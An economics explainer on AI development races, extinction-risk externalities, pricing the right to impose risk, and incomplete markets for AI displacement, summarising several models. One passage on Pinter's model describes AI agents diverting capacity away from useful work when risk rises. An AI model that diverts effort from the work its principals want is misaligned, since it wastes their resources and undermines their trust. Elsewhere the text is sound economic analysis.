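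These results offer some hope about very large risks, but the firms count only their own lost profits, so they may race even when the risk to everyone else is far too high.

### The number of developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the effect of racing in an illustrative scenario. Three labs racing at full speed take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If racing instead carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule reduces it to about 4%.

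Racing labs go faster because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds and wants a head start in the contest for commercial leadership. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month's delay if it reduces the accumulated hazard by at least 0.0025. A lab that counts only a third of the danger requires a reduction of 0.0075, and one that also competes for commercial leadership requires 0.083.

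The two causes reinforce each other, so their shares of the gap depend on which one Gan removes first. On average across the two orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap when racing carries a 75% risk and 44% when it carries a 25% risk. Because Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, these shares illustrate the mechanism rather than measure actual labs. The common rule also ignores customers' gains and outsiders' losses, so 6% is not the planner's optimum.

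If only one of the three labs slows to the common pace, the other two reduce the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as a common rule would produce. On 29 September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls and audits. The accord does not limit speed, so it leaves the incentive to race unchanged in the model.

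Rival labs would choose the common pace without a rule in one case, if every lab published every advance immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its research added to the shared technology. In practice, labs keep some work private or release it late. Publishing everything would also let foreign rivals use the results.

In Gan's scenario, adding labs raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Each added lab brings its own computing power, so in a real industry part of this increase could come from greater total resources. Gan's main calculation, however, holds the danger at any given pace constant.

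*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) separates the effect of the number of firms from the effect of the industry's total resources. In its model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. Dividing the same total among more firms shifts resources toward speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives.

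A simple contest shows why more firms can have this effect. Suppose each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. A firm that becomes 1% faster raises its chance by 0.5% if it has one equal rival, and by 0.9% if it has nine. The gain is smaller with one rival because the firm then accounts for half of the total speed, rather than a tenth, so its extra speed does more to raise the total against which its share is calculated.

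Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm, after allowing for disaster, only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though the expected value is negative. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a disaster would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well try to win.

In Tan's example, a safe AI is worth 25, and more competition leads developers to cut safety until the chance of a safe AI falls from 90% to 80%. The first developer's payoff falls from 2.5 to −10, but the rival's payoff falls to −20, so going first is still better.

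Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they use some of the resources for safety. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources increase the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in an industry with many firms but increase it in one with two or three. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

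A sole developer would have no race to win, but it would still ignore most of the harm to outsiders, and it could charge monopoly prices. Even without a merger, a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly and spending more on safety can lead its rivals to slow down, which may benefit them all. A cautious government project could have a similar effect. Gan's results suggest caution about relying on commitments, because rivals can respond to a small slowdown by speeding up if the prize is small compared with the value they would keep without winning it.

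### Learning about the danger

A developer may not know how dangerous its AI is, and the right level of risk can change as evidence accumulates. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can adopt a new technology while society learns about its risks. In their model, the best adoption path is gradual, typically slow at first and faster later.

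Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of being dangerous, which would mean a 10% chance of disaster each year, and is otherwise harmless. If other sectors use it for four years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 0.9⁴/(1 + 0.9⁴), or 40%. Hospitals would gain $2 billion a year from the AI, but a disaster there would cost $50 billion. The expected loss from using it in hospitals is 50% × 10% × $50 billion = $2.5 billion a year at first, and $1.98 billion a year after four years without a disaster. A planner would therefore keep the AI out of hospitals for at least four years.

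If the hospitals bore only a fifth of the harm, their own expected loss would start at $0.5 billion a year, and they would adopt the AI immediately. Acemoglu and Lensman find more generally that private adoption is inefficient when firms do not bear all the damage they may cause.

They also find that faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. A sector that adopts an AI today gains from today's version, but if it cannot easily remove the AI later, it may suffer a disaster caused by a much more powerful version.

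Applying the same rule to every sector would help but usually would not produce the best outcome. In the example, a tax would have to exceed $1.5 billion a year to keep the AI out of hospitals at the start. A tax that high would also prevent a harmless use worth $1 billion a year.

Learning can also make competing firms too cautious. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find that competition may cause premature deployment or too little entry, because firms can learn from their rivals' experiments without paying for them. If the first company to test an AI would lose $3 million but save ten others $1 million each, the test would be worth doing for the industry, but each company would prefer to wait for another to run it.

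A developer's clean record is almost no evidence about the risk of a very rare disaster. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the example release carries its 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of extinction and a 50% chance that it carries none. After ten safe years, the chance that it carries the risk has fallen only to 49.998%. Developers would therefore have to learn about such risks from tests that can find a fault before it causes a disaster.

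### The gap in the example release

Suppose the company behind the example release has 100,000 owners and employees, each of whom values their life at $10 million. The yearly extinction risk costs them $10 million in total. If the company owes nothing for harm to outsiders, the other two losses add very little, so a profit of just over $10 million a year would be enough for it to release the model. The cost to all Americans is $35.1 billion. Even if the owners and employees were rich enough to value their lives at $1 billion each, the risk would cost them only $1 billion.

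Suppose the release earns the company $5 billion a year and gives users another $15 billion. The total benefit of $20 billion is less than the $35.1 billion cost, so the planner would reject the release, but the company would go ahead. If a rival were about to launch an equally dangerous model in its place, holding back would not protect the company's own people, so the company would ignore even the $10 million.

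The company would also reject worthwhile precautions. A precaution that halved the extinction risk for $1 billion a year would be worth $17 billion to Americans as a whole but only $5 million to the company's owners and employees. If the precaution also delayed the release by three months, the company would lose $1.25 billion in profit, and perhaps its lead over a rival.

The company might also decline to release a model that passes the planner's test. This would happen if the model were a medical one that brought patients $40 billion a year in benefits but could not earn enough to cover its costs.

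## Testing whether complete risk markets would close the gap

The company behind the example release would go ahead even though the release costs Americans $35.1 billion a year, most of it uninsurable, and brings only $20 billion in benefits. Complete risk markets would help people share the losses, but they would not change the company's decision unless it also had to buy the right to put people at risk.

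### The first welfare theorem and state-contingent claims

The case for complete markets rests on the first welfare theorem. *The Organization of Economic Activity* (Arrow 1969) calls the theorem's main condition the universality of markets. Everything that affects a person's well-being must be something the person buys or sells at a given price, and what a firm can produce must not depend on other people's decisions. If this condition holds, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient.

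To prove this, suppose another outcome would make someone better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, the better-off person's new bundle of goods must cost more than they can spend, or they would already have bought it. Nobody else's new bundle can cost less than their present one, or they could have bought it and had money left for something better. Together, the new bundles would cost more than everything the economy has and can produce, so the outcome is impossible. The proof fails if a factory's smoke makes a neighbour ill, because the neighbour did not choose the smoke at a market price.

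Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu extended the theorem to risk in the 1950s by introducing state-contingent claims. A state is a full description of how uncertain events turn out, and each claim pays $1 in one state and nothing in the others. Risk markets are complete when there is a claim for every state, which lets people move money between any two states at market prices. Insurance policies and company shares are rough real-world versions of these claims.

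Suppose Ana and Ben each have $100,000, and Ana can release an AI that earns her $3,000. There is a 10% chance that the AI has a hidden flaw, in which case releasing it destroys $50,000 of Ben's wealth. They can trade claims that pay out if the AI has the flaw and claims that pay out if it doesn't. Both have log utility and take prices as given, as they would if thousands of similar pairs traded the same claims and faced the same flaw.

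If Ana releases the AI, Ben buys protection from her. A claim that pays $1 if there is a flaw costs about 13 cents. This is more than its expected payout of 10 cents because a flaw makes the two of them poorer in total, so a dollar is worth more to them then. The table shows what each ends up with.

| | Ana, no flaw | Ana, flaw | Ben, no flaw | Ben, flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
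| Release, no claims | $103,000 | $103,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Release, with claims | $106,400 | $80,200 | $96,600 | $72,800 |
| No release, Ben pays Ana $4,500 | $104,500 | $104,500 | $95,500 | $95,500 |

With the claims, a flaw costs each of them about a quarter of their wealth, and no further trade in claims would help them both.

### Insurance without permission

The claims make the release less harmful to Ben, but they do not stop it. Ana earns $3,000 from the release whether or not the AI has a flaw, and she needs nobody's consent. Selling protection to Ben does not discourage her either, because she owes him the money if the AI has a flaw, even if she never releases it.

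The release is still inefficient. With the claims, it is worth as much to Ana as a certain $103,400 and to Ben as a certain $93,900. Both would be better off if Ben paid her $4,500 not to release, as the last row shows. They cannot reach that outcome by trading claims on the flaw, because those trades do not let Ben pay Ana to change her decision.

*On monotone completion of risk markets* (2025) introduces a mechanism that completes a risk market in steps, raising welfare at each step. Such a mechanism could improve how Ana and Ben share the loss, but Ana still would not need Ben's permission.

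The same problem appears in Pinter's much fuller model, where households can trade claims on both possible outcomes, a common loss and no loss. Because the households have log utility, the risk of a loss does not lower the market value of a firm's dividends. A loss shrinks the dividends but makes each remaining dollar more valuable in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel.

In Pinter's numerical illustration, the market installs one unit of AI capacity, while the social optimum is about 0.86. At the market's level, installing slightly more capacity reduces utility by 0.200 per unit added and brings society a benefit of only 0.141. Part of the gap arises because more capacity directly raises the chance of a common loss. The higher risk also makes useful work less rewarding for the AI agents, so they divert more capacity. Expansion also raises wages, which reduces the return on useful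 work and encourages diversion even if the risk stays the same.

These effects can also lead the market to build too little AI capacity, as happens in one industry of a two-industry example. Expanding capacity in that industry makes the other's product scarcer and more valuable, which draws the other industry's AI agents back to useful work and reduces total diversion. Even with complete claims, then, the market can build too much AI or too little.

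### Pricing the right to impose risk

Arrow's solution is to treat the externality as a missing market. He counts an action's effect on each person as a separate product with its own price. If the effect is harmful, the person who acts has to pay the person harmed.

Ben's expected loss is $5,000, so if Ana had to buy his permission to release the AI, he would ask for at least that much. Her profit would be only $3,000, so she would not release it. If Ana had the right to release it, Ben could pay her between $3,000 and $5,000 not to. The AI stays unreleased in both cases. This illustrates the argument, associated with the economist Ronald Coase, that if bargaining costs nothing and it is clear who holds the right, the parties reach an efficient outcome whoever holds it, although the holder ends up richer.

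Extinction risk differs from Ben's loss because everyone bears it at once. In an ordinary market, people pay the same price for apples and buy different amounts, but everyone gets the same amount of a shared danger, so prices have to differ between people instead. The economist Erik Lindahl proposed such personal prices for shared goods, and they work for shared dangers too.

Such prices lead back to the planner's rule in Jones's model. Suppose a developer runs its AI for one more year, and each person consumes c. The chance δ of extinction costs a person δ·u(c) in expected yearly utility. A permanent payment of m dollars a year adds about m·u′(c). The smallest payment that the person would accept makes the two equal:

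m = δ·u(c)/u′(c) = δ·v·c.

With N people, the developer pays N·δ·v·c. The extra year of AI raises total consumption by N·g·c. If the developer can collect all of that gain, it keeps the AI running as long as

N·g·c ≥ N·δ·v·c, or v ≤ g/δ.

The developer therefore stops when v = g/δ, as the planner does. In Jones's example, 10% growth brings $4,000 per person, and each person asks for $2,400 to accept a 1% yearly risk or $4,800 to accept a 2% risk. The developer can afford to pay for the 1% risk but not the 2% risk.

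The derivation assumes that everyone consumes the same amount. With risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes twice the average would ask for about 21 times as much compensation for the same risk as someone who consumes half the average. A market in permission to impose risk would therefore give far more weight to the lives of the rich. Its outcome could be efficient and still differ from the optimum of a planner who values every life equally, as US agencies do.

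For the example release, the formula gives each American $2.50 a year for 40 years, which matches the earlier figure of $100 for each year of the extinction risk. The company would owe $34 billion for that risk, and the other two losses would raise each person's price to $103.

People would also take into account what they gain from the release. If the users' $15 billion benefit is spread evenly, it is worth $44 to each American, so each would accept $59 instead of $103. The company would owe $20 billion and earn $5 billion, so it would cancel the release. The medical model brings patients $40 billion a year, or $118 per American. Each American would therefore pay $14 for the release to go ahead, and the company could launch a model that it might otherwise abandon.

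Precautions would also become worthwhile for the company. Halving the extinction risk would save it $17 billion a year in payments. Without complete risk markets, the company would count only the reduced risk to its own people, worth $5 million.

The payments would also remove the incentive to race in Tan's model. In the earlier example, deployment cost 10 and exposed each of two rivals to an expected disaster loss of 10. If the first to deploy had to pay the other 10, it would bear total costs of 30, while the other would break even. Neither would then want to go first until the AI was worth 33.3, the value at which the two together break even. The charge would have to apply to both rivals, because a developer who expected an exempt rival to deploy would still have a reason to deploy first.

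### Paying before the harm

Efficiency does not require compensating the victims of extinction, which would be impossible. In *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, Cook and Graham (1977) find that a rational person will usually not fully insure things that money cannot replace, such as good health, a pet or the life of a child, even when the premium equals the expected claim.

People buy insurance to have money when it is most useful, and a terrible loss does not always make money more useful. When a parent who earns the family's income dies, the family is short of money, so life insurance helps. The death of a young child is at least as terrible but does not reduce the family's income, and few parents would give up money now to be richer if their child died.

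Suppose someone with $100,000 and log utility would pay up to $20,000 to save a family portrait, and that an extra dollar is equally useful to them with or without it. They would need $25,000 to be fully compensated for its loss. They would not insure it even at an actuarially fair price, but they would pay about $223 to remove a 1% chance of losing it, which implies a value of about $22,300. Cook and Graham prove that this value must lie between the other two, $20,000 and $25,000 here, for things that people value more as they grow richer.

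Someone who wants to impose the 1% risk could pay the owner $223 in advance or promise $25,000 if the portrait is lost. The owner would be equally happy with either, but the promise costs more, $250 on average, because it pays out when the owner has no special use for the money. Whoever made the promise would also have reason to spend up to $250 to avoid a risk that the owner would accept for $223.

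Extinction is the extreme case because money is worth nothing afterward, so an efficient market needs a price of $100 on the risk in advance and no payment later. The survivable catastrophe destroys income and property that money can replace. People would want cover for those losses, but it would cost more than the expected loss. Cook and Graham's fair insurance requires a large group of insurers whose total wealth is the same whatever happens, and a $2 trillion loss would make almost everyone poorer at the same time.

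### Whether the conditions can hold for frontier AI

A claim that pays after extinction cannot exist, but its absence does no harm, because nobody would pay for money that arrives after everyone is dead. Arrow points out that a market may be missing because the most any buyer would pay is less than the least any seller would accept, which by itself is no sign of inefficiency. However, people do care today about the right to impose the risk, and the company could pay for that right while they are alive.

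Future generations are a more serious problem, because they cannot sell permission. Counting one further generation, as Jones does, would add $68 billion a year to the price. A trustee could sell permission on their behalf, but would have to calculate the price as a planner does.

In Arrow and Debreu's model, traders also keep every promise, but a company with $100 billion in reachable assets cannot pay $2 trillion after a catastrophe. Payment in advance solves this problem for the right to impose risk, because the company pays each year before it knows whether anything will go wrong and loses permission if it stops paying. Insurance against the catastrophe itself would still need sellers able to pay $2 trillion.

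The price has to depend on the risk the company imposes. If Americans sold permission for a flat $100 each, the company would gain nothing by making the model safer after the sale. Arrow notes that a contract cannot depend on an event unless both parties will be able to tell whether it has happened. A household cannot tell a 1 in 100,000 risk from a 1 in 10,000 risk, so it would need an inspector both sides trusted.

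Price-taking is harder to achieve. Each American would be the only seller of their own permission, and each developer would be the only buyer of permission for its own release. In Arrow's example, a lighthouse keeper can exclude ships that have not paid by switching off the light as they approach, but with one keeper and one ship, there is no competition to set the price. If bargaining is costly, it may be best to provide the light free.

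The company would need consent from all 340 million sellers, because nobody can expose some Americans to extinction and spare others. Any one seller could therefore block the release. Arrow compares this to buying many small plots of land for one large project, where each owner of an essential plot can demand the project's entire gain. The medical model is worth $4.9 billion a year more than the harm it does, so a single person who insisted on $5 billion could stop it. Governments deal with landowners who hold out by forcing them to sell at an official price instead of their asking price.

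Giving the company the right would not help much, because Americans would then have to raise about $15 each to match its $5 billion profit, and everyone would prefer that others paid.

Even without holdouts, the contracts would be expensive. Coase explained the existence of firms by the costs of negotiating, writing and enforcing contracts (Ruffin, *Externalities, Markets, and Government Policy*). At $15 a contract, reaching agreement with every American would cost $5.1 billion, more than the medical model's whole net benefit. Chavas, in *Coase Revisited*, shows that Coase's result can survive transaction costs, in that efficient management of an externality is still consistent with maximising the parties' total profit. That result is little help if the cheapest arrangement for 340 million people is to make no contracts.

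A market outcome can be efficient even when people disagree about the risk. Arrow's version of the theorem allows each person to have their own probabilities, and it defines an outcome as efficient if nobody could gain, by their own estimate, without someone else losing by theirs. Suppose half of Americans put the yearly extinction risk at 1 in a million and the other half at 1 in 10,000. Each person in the first group would ask for $10 and each person in the second $1,000, for a total of $172 billion instead of $34 billion. If the true risk were 1 in 100,000, this market would block some releases that a well-informed planner would accept. If everyone believed the risk was 1 in a million, the total would be only $3.4 billion, and the market would allow releases that the planner would reject. Both outcomes could be efficient by Arrow's definition.

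Even with honest sellers and free contracts, an equilibrium, meaning a set of prices that balances supply and demand, may not exist. Arrow needs only universal markets to show that an equilibrium is efficient, but he also assumes convexity to guarantee that one exists. Convexity roughly means that an average of two feasible or desirable choices is itself feasible or at least as desirable. Starrett (1972), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in the theory of externalities*, found that harmful externalities can violate this assumption.

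*Externalities and Fundamental Nonconvexities* (Murty, 2006) explains that the difficulty arises because a victim firm can always shut down. Suppose a laundry makes a profit of $1,000 a day, and smoke from a factory reduces it. If the price of permission is one cent per unit of smoke, the laundry can close and offer to accept a million units for $10,000. At any positive price, it can earn more by offering more units, but the factory wants only a limited number. At a price of zero, the factory wants to emit smoke but the laundry refuses to accept any, so no price makes the amount offered equal the amount wanted.

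AI catastrophes have the same feature, since further damage to a ruined business or a dead person does them no more harm. A company that expects one developer's AI to destroy it would sell unlimited permission to all the others. People are less likely to do this with their own lives, because they cannot spend the proceeds after death. In Jones's model, the logarithm of expected utility is −h + ln u(c), where h is the total hazard a person accepts. This expression is concave, so it satisfies the convexity assumption. People sell no permission at a low price and a limited amount at a higher one. This protection against unlimited sales weakens if they can spend the money before the danger arrives, or if they care mainly about heirs who would survive them.

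Limiting the rights that people have to sell is one way to prevent unlimited sales. Smith and Conley (2004), in *Existence and Efficiency of a Price-Taking Equilibrium in an Economy*, build on earlier work by Boyd and Conley that treats nature's capacity to absorb waste as a fixed resource. They prove that an equilibrium exists when people own and trade rights of this kind. *Externality, Convexity and Institutions* also argues that harmful externalities have no special link to non-convexity.

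Murty accepts this for resources in fixed supply but not for harmful by-products such as pollution, which firms can keep producing. AI risk is more like a by-product. A government could still cap the total risk at, say, 1 in 10,000 a year and give each citizen an equal share of the permits, but it would have to choose the cap. Murty instead suggests that people agree unanimously on the amount while firms respond to prices, which would again let a single person hold out.

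### How to recognise a faulty argument

A faulty argument from complete markets usually goes straight from "everyone can hedge" to "the amount of AI development is efficient". It leaves out either the payment from developers to the people they endanger or the people who do not survive.

Chen's paper makes the second mistake. It argues that a household that cannot hedge its income against AI may want to block AI development, but that with complete markets it would never block socially efficient development. The paper counts development as efficient if total consumption rises in every outcome short of extinction. With Jones's utility function and risk aversion of 2, the baseline leap in AI, which raises consumption by 50%, lifts yearly utility only from 6 to 6.33. That gain justifies an extinction risk of at most 5.3%. Under Chen's definition, the leap would be efficient even if it had a 90%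 chance of killing everyone. In a preface he wrote without AI, Chen says the result is incorrect as written and holds only if the model excludes extinction.

Doubling the number of people at risk, with the developer's profit unchanged, is a simple test for the first mistake. If the developer must buy the right to impose the risk, its bill for extinction in the example release rises from $34 billion to $68 billion. If the developer's calculation doesn't change, the developer has that right for free in the model, however many claims people can trade.

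## Testing what missing hedges do on their own

Suppose a new AI carries no risk of accident, catastrophe or extinction. It may still change what people earn, and no insurer will insure households against their skills losing value. With complete markets, households could trade that risk away before the AI arrived. Without those markets, releasing the AI can still be a bad idea, and people may also reject a release that would have made everyone richer.

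### Doing better with the same assets

A market with missing hedges usually does worse than one with a full set, but the comparison is not very useful to a government that cannot create the missing contracts either. In a 1967 paper on the stock market, the economist Peter Diamond proposed a fairer test. An outcome is constrained efficient if a planner limited to the existing assets could not make anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

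The market in Diamond's own model passes the test. The model has two dates, one good, a safe bond and shares in firms. Suppose the good is rice and the firms are rice farms. A planner could give Ana more shares and Ben fewer, but after the harvest each would still eat the rice that their assets yield. Ana and Ben have already traded until no further swap would help both, so the planner cannot improve on the result.

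Diamond also assumed that a firm can grow or shrink but cannot change how its output varies across states of the world. An AI company does change this when it chooses between speed and safety. Magill and Quinzii (2023) explain in *Incomplete Markets* that shareholders may then disagree about what the company should do, because market prices no longer determine what a dollar is worth in each state. For example, a shareholder who would lose her job in an AI boom wants the company to pay out more in a boom than its founder wants. Jacques Drèze proposed in 1974 that firms average their shareholders' valuations, weighted by the number of shares each holds, but he found cases where this rule is not constrained efficient.

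Diamond's result also depends on having one good and two dates. In *On the Optimality of Equilibrium when the Market Structure is Incomplete* (1975), Hart found that the market can fail the test when there are more goods or more dates. He also found a case in which adding one security makes everyone worse off, so opening a single market in AI risk might not help. Joseph Stiglitz's *The Inefficiency of the Stock Market Equilibrium* (1982) confirmed that the market passes only in special cases when there is more than one good.

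In *Existence, Regularity, and Constrained Suboptimality of Competitive Allocations*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1985) proved that in almost any economy of the kind they study, a tiny reshuffle of the existing assets can make everyone better off once goods prices have adjusted.

### How prices move risk between people

Magill and Quinzii give an example with wages and savings. Households save today, and tomorrow a firm combines their savings with their labour. Some households will turn out to be more productive than others, and none can insure against being less productive.

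Suppose half the households are lucky and supply 1.5 units of labour, while the unlucky half supply 0.5. The wage is $40,000 a unit, and every household also receives $20,000 from its savings, so a lucky household has $80,000 and an unlucky one $40,000. If everyone saves slightly less, capital becomes scarcer, which lowers the wage and raises the return on capital. When the wage falls by 1%, a lucky household loses $600 and an unlucky one loses $200, while each gains $400 from the higher return. The lucky household ends up with $79,800 and the unlucky one with $40,200.

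Saving less also leaves each household with less capital tomorrow. For a small change, the extra consumption today makes up for that loss, because each household had already chosen the level of saving that balances the two. The price change therefore works like a small insurance policy. No household can obtain it alone, because one household's savings do not change the wage.

People save too much here, but in other cases they can save too little. Dávila, Hong and colleagues (2012) find that which one happens depends on where the poor get their income. If the poor live mainly on wages, more capital helps them by raising wages.

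The same kind of effect can make people take too little risk or too much. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, imagine two groups who produce different goods and trade them after learning which of two states has occurred. (A pecuniary externality is an effect on other people that works through prices.) In their first example, one group produces better in the first state and the other in the second. Each producer limits their risk by putting some effort into their weaker state. In equilibrium, a producer makes 1.115 units in their good state and 0.443 in their bad one. If everyone took more risk and made 1.204 and 0.398, expected utility would rise from 1.2091 to 1.2106 for both groups. Each group's good state is the other's bad state, so its extra output lowers the price the other group pays when that group is producing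 little.

That gain is very small. In Lee and Zeckhauser's second example, which has different production costs, everyone would gain by taking less risk. They also find that this kind of inefficiency disappears if everyone faces the same opportunities and the same luck, because prices then cannot move risk from one person to another. This exception does not apply to workers and the owners of AI companies.

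A planner would need to know a lot about people's preferences and incomes to make these corrections. Magill and Quinzii see the planner as a way to prove that the market is inefficient, not as a practical policy, although in their wage example it would help to tax the return to capital and share the revenue equally among everyone. They also note that most of these models do not explain why the hedges are missing. If private insurers don't sell them because people can hide their income, a government that tries to help may face the same problem.

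### Automation that moves too fast

Firms may automate too quickly if displaced workers cannot borrow. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi model workers who take time to move to new jobs and cannot borrow against the higher income they will earn later. A firm that automates ignores how it lowers these workers' income when they most need cash.

Beraja and Zorzi find that a government should slow automation even if it does not care about reducing inequality. In their quantitative model, the best policy raises welfare by 4%, and slowing automation still brings important gains when social insurance is generous.

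In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation lowers long-run consumption when many workers are exposed to it, retraining goes badly, old capital becomes obsolete and few people own the gains. It raises consumption when productivity grows more and ownership is broader. Evidence on AI adoption, wages and share ownership puts the current economy near the boundary between these two scenarios.

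### AI shares as a partial hedge

Chen studies the opposite danger, that households block an AI because they cannot hedge against it. The model builds on *Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2012), which examines how innovation harms existing firms and older workers. Some of the gains go to later generations, who cannot agree in advance to share them. The older generation therefore faces "displacement risk" and will pay more for shares that do well when innovation is fast.

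In Chen's model, displacement comes in a single jump, a singularity that multiplies total consumption by 1 + η and the household's share of it by φ. In the baseline, η and φ are both 0.5, which gives the 25% loss described earlier, and listed AI shares are the household's only hedge.

AI companies pay 15% of all dividends before the singularity and 32% afterward. Since total dividends also grow by half, AI dividends rise to 3.2 times their earlier level, while other companies' dividends rise to only 1.2 times. AI shares therefore pay the most after the household has lost a quarter of its consumption and needs the money more. With Chen's risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household as before (0.75⁻⁴).

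The table shows the price of each kind of share as a multiple of its yearly dividend.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares, no extinction risk | Other shares, no extinction risk | AI shares, if 20% of singularities kill everyone | Other shares, if 20% of singularities kill everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.2% | 11.5 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 10.6 |
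| 0.8% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 17.4 | 11.4 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 | 12.0 |

With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity and no extinction risk, AI stocks cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other stocks. Most of that premium comes from the missing hedge. If the household kept its share of consumption, it would be 50% richer after a singularity and would value extra money less. Both kinds of stock would then trade at about nine times dividends.

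Real share prices are only weak evidence for this. The technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015, but faster earnings growth explains part of that, and the S&P 500 also contains many AI companies. If private AI companies listed their shares, households could hedge more of the risk.

A high share price also lets listed AI companies raise money more cheaply, so households' demand for a hedge could speed up the change they want protection from. Chen's model leaves out this effect because it treats the chance of a singularity as fixed.

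### When a household would block AI

Chen then adds a good singularity, in which the household's share of consumption rises, and lets the household veto AI development. Suppose total consumption is 1, the household's share is 0.7, and either kind of singularity raises total consumption to 1.5. A good singularity has a 70% chance and would double the household's share, but a share cannot exceed 1, so the household consumes the full 1.5. A bad one has a 30% chance and halves the share to 0.35, so the household consumes 0.525. On average, the household would consume 1.21, which is 73% more than it does now.

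With risk aversion γ above 1, Chen's utility function is c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), which is always negative. The household gains from the singularity if expected utility is closer to zero than current utility, which means that

0.7 × (1.5/0.7)^(1−γ) + 0.3 × (0.525/0.7)^(1−γ) < 1.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Left-hand side | Household's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | accept |
| 5 | 0.98 | accept |
| 6 | 1.28 | refuse |
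| 10 | 4.00 | refuse |

At a risk aversion of 6, the household turns down an AI that would certainly raise total consumption by half. If it could trade claims on each kind of singularity, it could give up some income in the good one for more in the bad one. Total consumption is the same in both, so at fair odds the household could consume 1.21 in each. Chen uses a lower figure of 1.05, which assumes the household would keep its 70% share. Both figures are above its current consumption, so it would accept the AI however much it dislikes risk.

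This calculation ignores the cost of a veto. Chen assumes that stopping AI would cost the household 1% of its consumption forever, while a singularity has only a 1% chance of arriving each year. Under these assumptions and with no extinction risk, the household accepts AI at a risk aversion of 8 and refuses it at 9, and Chen's example uses 10. These values are high compared with the 1 to 3 that Jones considers, so the blocking result is weak for a 25% loss.

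It is stronger for a larger loss. Chen also considers a singularity that raises total consumption tenfold but cuts the household's share to a twentieth of what it was, halving the household's consumption. With the same 70% chance of a good outcome and no veto cost, the household accepts the singularity at a risk aversion of 2 and refuses it at 3.

In this example, the AI's owners get nothing in the good outcome, so they would be unlikely to build it. But the result does not depend on this. If the household starts with a 40% share, the owners keep a fifth of consumption in the good outcome, and the household still accepts at 5 and refuses at 6.

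### The error about extinction

The AI agents that wrote Chen's paper in Claude Code revised it repeatedly and checked each version against 25 tests, but they missed the error in Proposition 3, which contains the blocking result. Chen blames his outline, which should have told the agents to leave out extinction, but adds that the testing agents should have noticed the problem.

The paper gives extinction a utility of zero. Since utility is negative at every level of consumption, this ranks extinction above being alive, however rich people are. At a risk aversion of 6, the household refuses because the left-hand side is 1.28, which is more than 1. If a quarter of singularities killed everyone, the left-hand side would fall to 0.75 × 1.28 = 0.96 and the household would accept, so a deadlier AI would be more attractive to it.

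Jones avoids this by adding a constant to utility that makes ordinary life better than death. With that change, extinction risk gives the household another reason to refuse, which no hedge can remove. Opposition to AI could therefore come from a missing hedge, fear of death or both, and letting households buy private AI equity would reduce only the opposition that comes from the missing hedge. This problem does not affect the share prices in the table, because a share pays nothing after extinction, whatever utility people assign to extinction.

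### Paying households after the event

If households cannot buy the missing equity, a government could promise to tax AI owners after a singularity and pay the money to households. Chen assumes that waste grows with the tax rate. In the main case, the fraction of revenue lost is half the tax rate, so a 30% tax wastes 15% of what it raises.

After the bad singularity in the baseline, the owners consume 0.975. A 30% tax would deliver about 0.25 of that to the household, which would then consume 0.77. That is 11% more than it started with, whereas without the tax it would consume 25% less. A tax of about 20% would be enough to prevent any loss to the household.

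The tax works even better after the tenfold singularity. Even if waste were nearly twice as high, so that a 30% tax lost 27% of its revenue, the household would still have 3.5 times its original consumption. A tax of less than 4% would be enough to prevent a loss.

With such a promise, the household would no longer have to block AI to protect its income. But it would have to believe that the government could still tax the owners after they became vastly richer, and that future politicians would keep the promise. Chen suggests designing these transfers in advance.

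### Why asset prices do not restrain extinction risk

Financial markets respond to expectations about AI, which might suggest that they could discourage dangerous development. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that rapid growth and a risk of extinction should each raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People see less need to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon, so lenders demand a higher return.

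In the simplest model, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + γg + δ,

where, as in Jones's model, ρ is the discount rate, g the growth of consumption and δ the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ = 1%, log utility and 2% growth, the rate is 3%. A 1% yearly risk of extinction would raise it to 4%, but so would one more percentage point of growth. A higher rate alone cannot show whether investors expect prosperity or death.

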